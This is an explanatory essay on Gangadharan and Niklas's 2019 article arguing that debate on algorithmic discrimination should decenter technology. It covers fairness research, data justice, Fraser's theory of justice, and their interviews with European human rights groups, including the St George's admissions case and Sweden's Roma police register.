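# Gangadharan and Niklas's "Decentering technology in discourse on discrimination": argument, evidence and reception

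## The debate the article entered

*Decentering technology in discourse on discrimination* (2019) is an article by Seeta Peña Gangadharan and Jędrzej Niklas, both then at the London School of Economics. They argue that debate about unfair algorithms centres on technology and so overlooks the institutions and social conditions that produce discrimination. They accept that automated systems do harm, but propose starting from marginalised people and the causes of their situation, and treating technology as one means of discrimination among several.

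### Algorithmic discrimination

Algorithmic discrimination is unfair treatment of people, often based on their social group, through automated or data-driven decisions. In *Between Antidiscrimination and Data*, the research report that preceded the article, Gangadharan and Niklas (2018) illustrate it with a British case from the 1980s.

Geoffrey Franglen, who worked at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, wrote a computer program to do the first sifting of applications, hoping to save labour and remove inconsistencies in how staff graded the forms. According to Lowry and Macpherson's *British Medical Journal* editorial *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), Franglen studied how staff made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores correlated 90 to 95 per cent with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the computer did all the initial selection. The application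 form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from racial minorities had a lower chance of an interview whatever their academic record. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin.

The case came to light through a test in November 1986. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, passed an office where an administrator, William Evans, was entering forms. Collier (2020) recalls in *A racist episode a necessary reminder* that Evans agreed to enter one half-finished application as that of a white man, and the program returned a score of 19. Evans then changed the applicant to a woman who was not white, and the score rose to 37. Lower scores were better, so the first version of the applicant would have been interviewed and the second rejected. Collier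 and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced British race relations law, and the commission found the school guilty of discrimination.

Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program introduced no new bias and reflected "that already in the system". St George's had a better record than most London medical schools. About 12 per cent of its students had non-European names, compared with 5 per cent at Westminster. Switching the program off would have returned selection to the people whose choices it copied. Those people had also had chances to notice the bias. According to Collier, a senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong, and when Evans raised concerns in 1984, a line manager told him to keep the matter confidential.

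In their report, Gangadharan and Niklas use St George's as an example of "bad" data, meaning records that carry old prejudices into new decisions. (They mistakenly describe the program as modelled on job recruitment data. Franglen modelled it on the school's own admissions decisions.) The commission recommended collecting more data by adding a question on racial origin to the application form, since nobody could tell whether a school was rejecting minority applicants without knowing how many had applied. Such figures are equality data, statistics about disadvantaged groups that people collect to expose and correct inequality.

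### Fairness research

The article addresses two academic fields. The larger is fairness, accountability and transparency research, or fairness research for short, in which researchers define, measure and correct unfairness in automated systems. Gangadharan and Niklas trace the field to Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 study of bias in computer systems and to work on data mining, which means searching large sets of records for patterns that can guide decisions.

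Deleting sex, ethnicity and similar attributes from a program's data does not stop it from discriminating, and Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) showed why in *Discrimination aware data mining*. Suppose a bank's past records yield the rule "refuse applicants from this district". The rule mentions no ethnic group, but anyone who knows from the census that nearly everyone in the district belongs to one minority can see that the bank is refusing that minority. This practice has long been called redlining. Pedreschi and colleagues defined it precisely and gave a formal result that connects apparently safe rules to discriminatory ones through background knowledge. They tested the method on a set of German credit records. St George's fits the pattern well, since surname and birthplace served as proxies for ethnicity, which was not recorded on the form.

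Later work made the approach more practical. In *Data mining for discrimination discovery* (2010), Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini proposed automatic procedures for searching for discrimination, including indirect discrimination that can be detected only by adding outside information such as census data. Kamiran and Calders studied how to train a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories, such as "grant" and "refuse") on discriminatory records so that it will not discriminate in future.

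Repair requires a definition of fairness, and the field has many. A conference tutorial that the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gave in 2018 had "21 fairness definitions" in its title. One of the best known is equal error rates across groups. Take a system that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. It makes a false positive when it flags someone who would not reoffend, and a false negative when it passes someone who would. For each group:

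- false positive rate = people wrongly flagged ÷ all people who do not reoffend
- false negative rate = people wrongly passed ÷ all people who do reoffend

The system meets the criterion if each rate is the same in every group. A system can be equally accurate for two groups and still fail it. In a made-up example, groups A and B each contain 100 people who will reoffend and 100 who will not. The system wrongly flags 40 people and wrongly passes 20 in group A, and wrongly flags 20 and wrongly passes 40 in group B. It is right about 140 of the 200 people in each group, an accuracy of 70 per cent. But people who will not reoffend are twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

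In a blog post about their report, Niklas and Gangadharan discuss the best-known case in the field, an investigation by the American newsroom ProPublica of software that scored defendants' risk of committing further crimes. The software wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants, and it mislabelled white defendants as low risk more often than Black defendants. Niklas and Gangadharan add that people have to judge which kind of error matters and how much of it is acceptable.

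This exactness is much of the field's strength. An outsider can check error rates using the predictions, the outcomes and each person's group, without seeing the program's code, which companies often keep secret. A court or regulator can then act on the resulting number. But the method depends on a trustworthy record of the right answers. At St George's the only available standard was the panel's own gradings, and an auditor who took those as correct would have found little error of any kind. Researchers in the field also discuss such difficulties. At the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness (2020), the legal scholar Ben Eidelson argued that if society distributes merit unjustly, predictions raise a separate concern that grows as they become more accurate.

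### Data justice

Data justice is research and activism that apply standards of social justice to the collection and use of data. Gangadharan and Niklas say that fairness research concentrates on what equality is, while data justice considers what equality is for. In the St George's case, a fairness researcher would want to correct the score. A data justice researcher would also ask who decides what makes a promising doctor, which patients go without doctors from their own communities, and whether applicants have any say in what a school does with their details.

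Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero (2022), in *Data justice*, date the field's rise to the aftermath of Edward Snowden's 2013 leak of documents about mass surveillance by American and allied intelligence agencies. Public debate at the time mostly weighed security and efficiency against privacy, as though surveillance affected everyone equally. Lina Dencik, Arne Hintz and Jonathan Cable objected to this framing in 2016. Environmental and labour activists had been far less alarmed by Snowden's disclosures than digital rights activists, and the three researchers wanted to make data part of the causes that environmental and labour activists already worked for.

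In 2017, Linnet Taylor proposed a more systematic framework with three pillars: visibility and invisibility, engagement and disengagement with technology, and antidiscrimination. The first two are pairs because people can be harmed both by being in a database and by being left out of one. A case in Gangadharan and Niklas's 2018 report shows both dangers. The Romanian census misses an estimated one million Roma, many of whom do not state their origin for fear of stigma or discrimination. The census figures inform public policy, including decisions about how much money to allocate. A rule that only minimised data about Roma would protect them from the harms of being recorded but leave them undercounted in those decisions.

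The field has an activist side. Dencik, Hintz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring data justice*, mention the Detroit Digital Justice Coalition, which worked with residents to identify harms that could result when public institutions collect data about them, and then wrote guidelines for more equitable practice. They also report a disagreement about the term "data justice". Some see it as an ideal that can guide reform. Others think "just data" is close to a contradiction while data systems serve an unjust economy. This second group uses the term only to criticize, because they fear reform would legitimize structures they want to overturn.

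Gangadharan and Niklas published alongside data justice researchers and share much of their outlook, but argue that both fields still centre on technology.

### Europe in 2017 and 2018

The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, with effect from 25 May 2018. The law gives people rights over information about them, sets stricter rules for sensitive data such as ethnic origin, requires impact assessments for risky uses of data, and contains safeguards for automated decisions. Niklas and Gangadharan saw these provisions as a possible tool against algorithmic discrimination, though hardly anyone had yet used data protection law this way.

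Privacy campaigners had helped to bring about the GDPR and had won major cases at the European Court of Justice, including the Austrian activist Max Schrems's 2015 victory over the transfer of Facebook users' data to the United States. Gangadharan and Niklas found that digital rights groups, which work mainly on privacy, data protection and free expression online, generally did not treat antidiscrimination as a priority. Groups that fought racism or poverty seldom turned to data protection law. The two kinds of group could also come into open conflict, since a privacy group tends to want authorities to hold less information about ethnicity, while an antiracist group may need more of it to prove discrimination.

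Most of the examples in the debate were American. Newspapers wrote about the retailer Target, which inferred from purchases that customers were pregnant and sent them coupons, and about the risk scores used in American courts. European media rarely covered how automated systems affected marginalised communities, and when they did, they tended to follow the American stories. Gangadharan and Niklas name one main exception, the databases and profiling tools that the EU and its member states were building to control migration and fight terrorism. Dencik and colleagues also describe the debate as "very US-focused", and they made work on other parts of the world an aim of their research group. European organisations that wanted to campaign on the subject therefore had few cases from their own countries to show ministers or judges.

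### From Leiden to the special issue

Gangadharan had already written about data profiling and digital inclusion, edited the 2014 essay collection *Data and Discrimination*, and co-led Our Data Bodies, a project on how data-driven technologies affect marginalised communities in the United States. Niklas had studied how public administrations use data and how this affects the rights of marginalised groups.

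The article grew from conversations at the Lorentz Center's workshop *Intersectionality and Algorithmic Discrimination*, held in Leiden from 18 to 22 December 2017. The workshop brought computer scientists together with lawyers, sociologists, media scholars and ethicists. Intersectionality is the study of how several kinds of disadvantage combine. The American legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw developed the idea in 1989 to criticise courts that recognised discrimination by race or by sex but could not deal with both together. The organisers thought work on algorithms was repeating this mistake by taking one category at a time. They also hoped to give fairness research a firmer base in Europe, though the article that grew from the workshop criticised that field's focus.

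By then Gangadharan and Niklas were already interviewing representatives of European human rights organisations. They published the results in May 2018 as the LSE report, with money from the Open Society Foundations, the grant-making network founded by the investor George Soros. The report places automated systems in a history of official registers that begins with a 1724 French royal decree ordering a register of beggars. It recommends funding digital rights groups to work on discrimination and helping antidiscrimination groups understand how "high-tech" discrimination bears on their work. Its chapter titles include "Limited Discourse", "Limited Engagement" and "Capacity Constraints", so a reader could easily conclude that the organisations were behind on the issue.

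The article draws on the same interviews but interprets them differently. Using the philosopher Nancy Fraser's theory of justice, Gangadharan and Niklas treat many of these organisations' distance from technology as a considered position that researchers could learn from. They presented the work in May 2018 at a conference on data justice at Cardiff University, which more than 200 people attended. The journal *Information, Communication & Society* received their manuscript that November and published it online on 13 May 2019. It appeared in a special issue of eight articles, all of which began as papers at the conference. The others included Anna Lauren Hoffmann's critique of American antidiscrimination law as a model for thinking about data, and Silvia Masiero and Soumyo Das's study of how India's biometric identity system affected recipients of food subsidies.

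## The argument for decentering technology

Gangadharan and Niklas argue that better engineering cannot end algorithmic discrimination, because discrimination comes from hierarchies of class, status and political power that exist with or without computers. They begin by criticising fairness research and data justice, then use Nancy Fraser's theory of justice to give technology a smaller place in the analysis. They make a good case that technical correction is not enough. They also say that automated systems are not the primary means of discrimination, which is much harder to show.

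### The criticism of fairness research

Gangadharan and Niklas object to the belief that technical changes are enough to address discrimination, not to the field's mathematics. People disagree about what equality requires, and each view calls for different remedies, such as new laws, new institutional procedures, or a change in how people treat those unlike themselves. An engineer can provide few of these remedies by adjusting a program.

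Gangadharan and Niklas also charge the field with leaving its moral assumptions unstated, drawing on Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford. In *Fairness in Machine Learning*, Binns (2017) starts from the mathematical result that, except in rare cases, no system can satisfy certain fairness measures all at once. Choosing between them is a moral decision. For job interviews, Binns suggests, it may be enough that equally qualified people have an equal chance. At airport security, a society might want officers to search every group at the same rate, even if the groups differ in risk, so that no group feels singled out.

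The software that ProPublica investigated scored defendants partly on whether their family, friends or neighbourhood had a high rate of crime. Luck egalitarians, philosophers who hold that people should not be worse off because of circumstances they did not choose, would object to this scoring even if the answers had no connection with race. A developer who only compares error rates between racial groups does not address this objection, perhaps without noticing it.

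Gangadharan and Niklas put the charge more strongly than Binns. He grants that some of the field's founding papers cite political philosophers, though in a "limited and somewhat ad-hoc way". *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) also notes that leading researchers defended their definitions by citing John Rawls, the American theorist of justice. It would be fairer to say that researchers used philosophy superficially, and later work supports this. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) reports a naive understanding of philosophical theories in the literature it surveys, and tries to match each fairness measure to the moral doctrine behind it.

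Gangadharan and Niklas add that the field may overrate "fairness constraints", the rules that developers build into a program to keep its results fair. They give no example, but Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, describe a developer who guarantees that a risk score will keep the racial gap in decisions below a certain percentage. The score goes to a judge, who does not always follow it. If the judge departs from it more often for one group, the guarantee no longer holds, even though the program works as designed.

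### Data justice and the concession to both fields

Gangadharan and Niklas criticize data justice less harshly. They credit its researchers with looking at social arrangements as well as software, but say its proposals return to managing data. Linnet Taylor wants people to participate meaningfully in decisions about data, and the political scientist Jeffrey Johnson recommends participatory design and more inclusive data science. Gangadharan and Niklas read data justice scholars as accepting the power of technology and assuming that it can be made just.

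This fits Taylor and Johnson better than the field as a whole. Dencik, Hintz and Cable want to make data part of environmental and labour activism, which is close to what Gangadharan and Niklas recommend. The activists who use "data justice" only as a criticism do not assume that data systems can be made just. The article does not discuss these exceptions at length, and its charge against data justice is based on a few paragraphs of summary.

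Gangadharan and Niklas criticise both fields but concede that the fields fill a gap in older theories of discrimination, which contain little about technology. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen defines discrimination by how people treat members of social groups, and legal scholars such as Timo Makkonen and Kimberlé Crenshaw examine institutions and combined disadvantages. None of them gives a detailed account of what a database or a scoring program contributes to discrimination.

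Gangadharan and Niklas argue that the same people often face discrimination even as its methods change. They worry that a researcher who studies one method closely may miss the others those people face. "'Who' matters as much as 'how,'" they write. They therefore want a theory that starts from the injustice and only then asks which tools people use to carry it out.

### Fraser's theory of justice

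Gangadharan and Niklas draw on the work of Nancy Fraser, an American philosopher at the New School for Social Research in New York. In *Abnormal Justice*, Fraser observes that people who argue about justice sometimes share basic assumptions. For decades after the Second World War, most assumed that justice meant a fair distribution of economic goods among the citizens of one country. Fraser calls argument within shared assumptions "normal justice", by analogy with Thomas Kuhn's "normal science", in which scientists work within an agreed framework. Justice becomes "abnormal" when people no longer agree on those assumptions, and Fraser thinks this has probably been the more common condition in history.

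Her example is a quarrel over trade. Unions in rich countries want to block imports from factories with poor labour and environmental standards. Workers' organisations in poorer countries call this protectionism. Meanwhile an American company tells a trade panel that Canada's strict labour and environmental laws are an illegal restraint on trade. The parties disagree about three things:

- **What** is at stake. Some see an unfair distribution of income, others a threat to a country's right to govern itself.
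- **Who** counts. The answer could be Canadians, all North Americans, or workers everywhere.
- **How** to settle such disagreements. Companies and governments turn to the panel, while protesters reject its authority and appeal to world opinion.

Fraser's answer to "what" has three parts, each with its own kind of injustice. Maldistribution occurs when economic structures deny people the resources they need to deal with others as equals. *Social Justice in the Age of Identity Politics* (Fraser, 1996), which sets out an earlier, two-part version of the theory, gives exploitation, confinement to badly paid work, and material deprivation as examples. Misrecognition occurs when institutions treat a group as less worthy of respect. Her examples there include making a group invisible and routinely disparaging it through stereotypes. Misrepresentation, which Fraser added later, occurs when the rules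 of decision-making deny people an equal voice.

Participatory parity is the test for all three categories. It requires social arrangements that allow everyone to take part in social life as peers. Anyone who alleges an injustice must show that current arrangements prevent this and that the proposed remedy would bring people closer to it. The test also applies across categories. For example, a welfare reform that raised poor people's incomes but required humiliating checks would reduce one obstacle to parity and add another.

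Fraser's proposal for "who" counts is that everyone subject to a governing structure deserves equal consideration in relation to it, whatever their citizenship. For the "how", she wants open public debate and democratic institutions that can make binding decisions. She rejects leaving these decisions to powerful states or to experts, whom she calls "justice technocrats".

Gangadharan and Niklas match the three questions to the three injustices, which Fraser does not do:

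| Question | Fraser | Gangadharan and Niklas |
|---|---|---|
| What? | Which kinds of injustice exist: economic, cultural and political | Economic distribution |
| Who? | Whose interests count | Recognition of social groups |
| How? | How to settle disputes about "what" and "who" | Political inclusion |

The slip barely affects their main argument, which relies only on the three injustices and participatory parity. But it leads them to miss two useful ideas. First, Europe's migration control databases are used to exercise power over people who have no vote there, and Fraser's principle would entitle those people to equal consideration. Second, Fraser objected to letting technocrats settle disputes over who counts. Her objection could extend to fairness measures, because if the choice between them is moral, engineers should not make it alone.

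### Technology as an "adjunct"

Fraser gives technology no particular place in her theory, so Gangadharan and Niklas infer one. They reason that discrimination grows out of hierarchies of class, status and political power, and that technology is not itself such a hierarchy. They conclude that technology assists injustice and exists alongside it, as an "adjunct" and not a "primary protagonist".

Gangadharan and Niklas make this argument most strongly about misrecognition. They say that status hierarchies originate in the symbolic realm, not the material one. Religion and other social institutions supply the ideas used to justify treating some people as inferior, and technology may amplify those ideas but does not generate them.

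Fraser's work supports this only in part. In her 1996 lecture, she associated cultural injustice with patterns of "representation, interpretation, and communication". But she also denied that misrecognition is merely a matter of what people think. In *Heterosexism, Misrecognition and Capitalism*, a reply to the philosopher Judith Butler, she calls it "an institutionalized social relation" that can exist in law, medicine or social welfare. If a welfare office's rules can deny people equal standing, a program that applies those rules can do so too. The program at St George's copied the panel's prejudice, but once in use, it was part of the institution that gave some applicants a lower status.

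Fraser also leaves her list of injustices open, because she says social movements may reveal new kinds, as earlier movements did when they showed that justice was about more than money. Someone might argue that control over data is a further source of injustice, but they would have to show that it produces harms people overlook when they use the existing categories. Gangadharan and Niklas do not consider this possibility. Fraser does not discuss technology, which doesn't tell us whether the argument is right.

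### An invented example

The claim that technical correction is insufficient needs much less theory, as a made-up case can show. A welfare office uses a program to decide who receives a benefit. The eligible claimants include 1,000 people born in the country and 1,000 immigrants. The program wrongly refuses 50 of the native-born claimants (5 per cent) and 150 of the immigrants (15 per cent). Developers then correct it, and it wrongly refuses 100 in each group.

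The error rates are now equal at 10 per cent. Fifty more eligible immigrants receive money that they need and have a right to, which is a real gain. But 50 more eligible native-born claimants go without, so the total number of wrongful refusals is still 200. Better developers might reduce the immigrants' error rate to 5 per cent while keeping the native-born rate at its original 5 per cent, in which case only 100 people would be wrongly refused.

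A benefits office could pass a strict fairness audit and still treat its claimants unjustly. The government might have cut the benefit so far that nobody can live on it, the office might send inspectors mainly to immigrants' homes, and claimants might have no say in how the office works. Fraser would call the cut maldistribution, the inspections misrecognition and the lack of a say misrepresentation. Each can prevent claimants from taking part in social life as peers, but none appears in the error rates.

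### Is technology the primary means of discrimination?

In their conclusion, Gangadharan and Niklas say that discriminatory data mining and unfair machine learning are significant problems but not the primary means by which discrimination "is or will be practiced". They say the same about data collection that involves no automation.

Nothing in the benefits example supports this. All 200 wrongful refusals came from the program, so in that office it may well be the main means of unfair refusal. Comparing automated with other discrimination across a society would require estimates of how many people each affects and how badly, and the article contains none. The words "will be" also make the claim a forecast, which would need some account of how many decisions institutions are likely to automate.

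Gangadharan and Niklas's argument from Fraser concerns the causes of discrimination, which are different from its means. At St George's, the prejudice came from the selection panel, but the school used the program to turn applicants away at the first stage. A society could have entirely human prejudices and still act on them mostly through software. Gangadharan and Niklas could drop the claim about primary means and keep their recommendation, since people who want to end discrimination need to deal with its causes whatever tools are used to discriminate.

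### Objections to the argument

Even if prejudice begins with people, automation may add harms. Binns remarks that one could regard algorithmic decision-making as "generalisation on steroids". A program applies one rule to everybody, whereas a prejudiced official affects only the cases they handle, and a colleague may decide differently.

Technology can also change what an institution tries to do. Selbst and colleagues note that courts punish people for several reasons, including deterrence, rehabilitation and confining dangerous people. A risk score measures only danger. Judges who see the score every day may come to give danger more weight than the other aims, and this could happen even if there were no existing prejudice for the program to amplify.

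Opacity is a less clear-cut problem. People who cannot see why a program refused them will struggle to contest the decision, but human judgement can be just as hard to inspect. Collier's test of the St George's program, for example, would be difficult to run on a human panel, because its members would remember the applications they had already read.

Gangadharan and Niklas offer a partial reply. They accept that technology can amplify injustice, and they want to recognise its specific effects "without claiming its totalizing effects". They also ask technical researchers to look harder at the harms that automated systems cause beyond their intended purpose. But they do not say when an amplified harm becomes a new one. One of their interviewees feared that automation would take away the hope of meeting a sympathetic person in a welfare office, a loss that the old bureaucracy had not caused.

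A different objection is that fairness researchers were already making many of these criticisms. Binns's paper appeared in the proceedings of the field's own conference. Selbst and colleagues presented theirs at the same conference in January 2019, between the journal's receipt of Gangadharan and Niklas's manuscript and its acceptance. They describe themselves as people invested in fairness research, and argue that fairness belongs to social and legal systems such as employment and criminal justice, "not properties of the technical tools within". They warn against five traps:

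- leaving part of the system, such as the judge, out of the analysis
- moving a program from one setting to another where its assumptions fail
- expecting mathematics to capture the full meaning of fairness
- ignoring how a new tool changes the institution that adopts it
- overlooking the possibility that the best solution involves no technology

The last of these comes very close to decentering. Gangadharan and Niklas do not mention the paper or reply directly to the objection, but their article does suggest a remaining difference. Selbst and colleagues advise designers to include at least one social element, such as an institution or a possible human action, when they decide what counts as the system. That advice still begins with a system, whereas Gangadharan and Niklas would begin with the people who face discrimination and might find that no system is involved. Even so, their description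 of the field as neglecting social context was already incomplete when they published it. The field's self-criticism has also continued, and at its 2025 conference de Troya and colleagues (2025) examined what researchers lose through abstraction.

Fraser's categories are also open to dispute. In *Unruly Categories* (1997), the American political philosopher Iris Marion Young attacked the two-part version of the theory. She agrees that some activists had neglected economic inequality, but thinks that setting the economy against culture is a remedy "worse than the disease". She argues that movements usually seek recognition as a means to economic and political justice. Many people who promote African-American identity, for example, hope that solidarity will bring services and jobs to Black neighbourhoods.

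Young also asks why there should be only two categories. She had earlier proposed five forms of oppression: exploitation, marginalisation, powerlessness, cultural imperialism and violence. She objects that Fraser reduces these to two categories and leaves no separate place for law, citizenship and public administration. When communities fight over a hazardous site, for instance, they care where it goes, but they may care more about who decides.

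Fraser, in *A Rejoinder to Iris Young*, replies that she had diagnosed a split in left-wing politics and did not invent it. As evidence she cites a march of Black men on Washington at which, she says, nobody raised an economic demand. Her later addition of political representation partly answers Young's complaint about the missing category, but not the objection that culture and economics are too entangled to separate.

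Gangadharan and Niklas cite Young's 1997 essay in a note, but as a forerunner of Fraser's ideas rather than a criticism of them, so they don't reply to it. They insist that the three injustices are connected and borrow Young's five forms of oppression in their introduction, which suggests that they would accept much of what she says. Their claim that technical correction is insufficient would still hold if her criticism were right, since a wrongful refusal can deprive a claimant of both money and respect, however the injustice is classified. The "adjunct" claim is more vulnerable because it depends on classifying technology as material and the origins of status as symbolic, and Young denies that anyone can cleanly separate the two categories.

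### What the authors recommend

Gangadharan and Niklas write that starting from marginalised people "does not exclude or devalue technically centered approaches", and they endorse data protection measures that serve those people. They want several approaches used together to address both discriminatory procedures and their outcomes. Researchers would study racist search results together with racism in other institutions, and compare harms that come from the data economy with harms that have little to do with it. In the benefits case, developers would still correct the error rates while other people fought the cuts, challenged the inspections and tried to win claimants a say.

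Gangadharan and Niklas also want technical researchers to take into account the history of the discrimination that a system is part of. The article does not explain how, but Binns says historical causes should influence which facts developers feed into a model and which inequalities they correct first when they cannot correct them all. In the invented welfare office, the program may have learned from years of inspections aimed at immigrants. Inspectors who visit one group more often will record more irregularities in that group, even if both groups behave the same way. A developer who knew this history would have reason to distrust the inspection records before trying to equalise anything.

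## What the interviews with European organisations found

Gangadharan and Niklas use their interviews to examine whether anyone already approaches discrimination in the way they recommend, and they conclude that many European human rights groups do. The interviews support this conclusion for ordinary databases but much less for automated systems, which few of the groups had dealt with.

### How the researchers ran the study

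Gangadharan and Niklas began with a list of 50 organisations, compiled from lists of grant recipients and networks of campaigners. They used maximum-variation sampling (choosing cases that differ as much as possible) and snowball sampling (using contacts to find further contacts). Between August 2017 and March 2018 they interviewed 30 people, typically senior staff, from 28 organisations. The interviews were semi-structured, with prepared questions that the researchers could adapt to each person's experience.

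Nine of the organisations spoke for specific groups, such as Roma, migrants or LGBTQ people. Eight worked on human rights in general, seven on digital or consumer rights, and four on poverty. Five worked in the United Kingdom and five in Poland, with two each in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, and one each in Croatia, Hungary and Ireland. Of the other nine, five were EU umbrella organisations and four were international organisations or networks.

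The researchers first tried out their questions on four people, who did not understand or identify with the terms "algorithmic discrimination" and "data-driven discrimination". They then broadened the questions to cover technology, data and discrimination in general, and asked about automation as a follow-up. In a few interviews they also described hypothetical systems to prompt discussion. This approach made the study workable, but it may also partly explain why algorithms came up so little, because people asked broadly about discrimination will probably talk about the kinds they deal with most.

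Gangadharan and Niklas sorted the interview answers into seven themes, looking for Fraser's three injustices among other things. They say technology was clearly central to only one theme, prices, and partly central to another, badly designed databases.

### Harm from ordinary databases

Interviewees rarely mentioned data or technology. Most connected discrimination with disrespect or with unequal rights and services, which Gangadharan and Niklas class as misrecognition and maldistribution. One described a police raid on a village in Slovakia in which officers beat Roma men, women and children. Others talked about discrimination against LGBTQ people at work, racial profiling of migrants by police, and contempt for poor people.

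When interviewees did discuss data, their most detailed examples involved little or no automation. According to Gangadharan and Niklas's 2018 report, Warsaw's authorities proposed a database of homeless people in 2010 that would have recorded illnesses and addictions. The authorities wanted it to manage welfare funds, but charities learned that courts and police would also have access and successfully opposed it. In Britain, the National Health Service gave the Home Office, which runs immigration enforcement, data on more than 1,297 migrants. Fizza Qureshi, director of the Migrants' Rights Network, told the researchers that some migrants were now putting off medical care until they had no choice.

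### The Swedish register of Roma

On 23 September 2013 the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* revealed that police in Skåne, in southern Sweden, had a register of more than 4,000 Roma. The dates of birth in it ran from 1894 to 2011. A police spokesperson first denied that the register existed. The next day the force admitted that it existed but denied that it was based on ethnicity.

Kommissionen mot antiziganism, a government commission on hostility towards Roma, collected the findings of the various investigations in *Registrering av romer* (2015). In July 2011 the police had started a file called "Conflict, Staffanstorp Roma", named after a place in Skåne. They later copied at least part of it into a larger file called "Kringresande", an old-fashioned word for travelling people. The larger file contained family trees with names, addresses and more than 4,600 personal identity numbers. More than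 1,000 of the people in it were under 15, and some were dead. Neither file stated its purpose or showed which people the police suspected of a crime.

In November 2013 the board that oversees police use of personal data found the register unlawful in several respects, mainly because its stated purpose was far too broad. Swedish law forbade the police to process data about people solely because of their ethnic origin, but the board decided that the police had not broken this rule. It reasoned that they had registered people as crime suspects or relatives of suspects. A prosecutor came to the same conclusion.

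The family trees weaken this reasoning. Police who start with a few Roma suspects and keep adding relatives will end up with a register of Roma, whatever they intended. In March 2015 the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who supervises public authorities, concluded that this had happened in practice, but did not dispute that the police had other reasons besides ethnicity.

In May 2014 the Chancellor of Justice, who handles claims against the state, decided to award 5,000 kronor to each person whose data the police had unlawfully processed in the register. The money was for the general faults in the register, not for ethnic discrimination. Kommissionen mot antiziganism found that some Roma did not apply because they did not want to reveal their ethnicity to an authority or feared ending up in another register. John Stauffer, legal director of the human rights organisation Civil Rights Defenders, told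 Gangadharan and Niklas that Roma were upset that the decision left out the discrimination, because "the ethnic aspect was the important one, the serious one".

Civil Rights Defenders sued the state in 2015 on behalf of eleven people, three of them children. A district court awarded them 30,000 kronor each in 2016, and an appeal court upheld the award on 28 April 2017. According to The Local's *Sweden to pay damages over Roma register* (2017), all eleven lived in Stockholm. None was a crime suspect or had any link to the Roma families whom the Skåne police had first mapped. The state could not explain why they were in the register, and the court found that ethnicity was the only reason.

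The Chancellor did not appeal. In May 2017, Civil Rights Defenders' *Swedish State to Pay Historic Damages to the Roma Community* announced that the Chancellor had accepted that the police registered all of the roughly 4,700 people for being Roma or closely related to Roma, and had extended the higher damages to all of them. This settled the dispute over ethnicity before the interviews began.

The case supports the argument for decentering. The police caused the harm with lists and family trees, and there was no scoring program with error rates to correct. The first payment gave people money but came without acknowledgement of what Fraser calls misrecognition. Data protection law was still important to the remedy. Gangadharan and Niklas report that the organisation combined privacy and antidiscrimination arguments in court and relied mainly on the rules about processing sensitive data.

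### People missing from the data

More than a third of the organisations took "data and discrimination" to mean collecting information about minorities. One interviewee had visited special schools for children with learning disabilities where about 90 per cent of the pupils were clearly Roma. The heads would say they did not know how many Roma children they had because they were not allowed to collect such data. The lack of figures makes it harder for campaigners to prove segregation in court and helps officials deny it.

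Supporters of equality data also saw its dangers. One warned people who wanted Roma included in ethnic monitoring to "be careful what you wish for", since the authorities could later use the figures against Roma. Another supported collection only if the data were anonymous and people chose their own category and gave consent. Digital and consumer rights groups were more worried about collecting data at all. An interviewee from one of these groups recalled a British plan to share government data with energy companies to help them find households in energy poverty. Antipoverty and environmental groups supported the plan, while privacy groups criticised it.

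Gangadharan and Niklas point out that the interviewees used "equality data" to mean fairly conventional research and saw it as only part of the answer, although the term might suggest a technical solution.

Other people were missing because of how officials had designed the databases. Migrants in Poland, including legal residents, can have trouble getting a PESEL, the national identity number. One interviewee described a mother trying to enrol her child in kindergarten through an online form that will not accept a child without a PESEL. She tries entering her own number, and eventually learns from a city helpline that the child does not qualify. When she goes to the kindergarten to explain in broken Polish, the response is "Ah… you are not from Poland?" In Sweden, identity numbers contain a gender marker, so people who change their legal gender get a new number and can lose access to their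 health history and customer records.

Gangadharan and Niklas accept that technology is central to these two cases, since better forms and numbering systems would remove part of the problem. But a new form would not change how kindergarten staff treat foreigners.

### Fears about automated welfare

Most of the published quotations about automated welfare come from two antipoverty interviewees. The one who feared losing the hope of meeting a sympathetic official also said that some staff in employment offices already "behaved kind of like computers". This person wanted to know what the designers of a new system would be trying to achieve, and whether they would want to refuse benefits to as many people as possible. The other said that technology should fit people, and that welfare offices needed experienced staff who could listen.

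These remarks fit the article's argument well because both interviewees traced the danger to how governments run welfare, but they were mostly about what might happen in future. The 2018 report contains a more concrete case that Gangadharan and Niklas left out of the article. One human rights organisation was already working on automated detection of tax and welfare fraud. Its interviewee did not know which factors the algorithm used but suspected that the type of neighbourhood might be one of them, and that it could indicate ethnicity or social status. The organisation was trying to investigate the kind of indirect discrimination that Pedreschi and colleagues had studied.

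### Harm to some people and harm to everyone

A small minority of interviewees, mainly from digital and consumer rights groups, discussed how companies use data to set prices and target advertising. One worried about advertisers who seek out people likely to be in financial trouble and offer them "toxic stuff". Technology was central to these interviewees' concerns, and they concentrated on how the pricing works and how to regulate it. Discriminatory pricing is also hard to prove. One interviewee explained that a sound test needs hundreds of automated price queries that are identical except for the characteristic being tested.

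The digital and consumer rights groups and one general human rights organisation cared most about privacy and data rights. They usually described surveillance as harming everyone equally, without mentioning particular groups. When they discussed algorithms, they tended to use well-known American examples. One digital rights interviewee said that privacy and free speech could attract support from across the political spectrum, whereas antidiscrimination belonged to a progressive politics that made some colleagues uncomfortable. "[W]e don't feel that we have a mandate to speak out against racism," this person said.

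Gangadharan and Niklas say that the other groups, by contrast, "see through" technology, meaning that they look past a database to the institution that uses it and the prejudice or policy behind it. For example, a privacy campaigner could object that the Warsaw proposal infringed a right that everybody has, whereas Adriana Porowska, who directs a charity for homeless people, complained that prisoners would have more rights than the people she helped.

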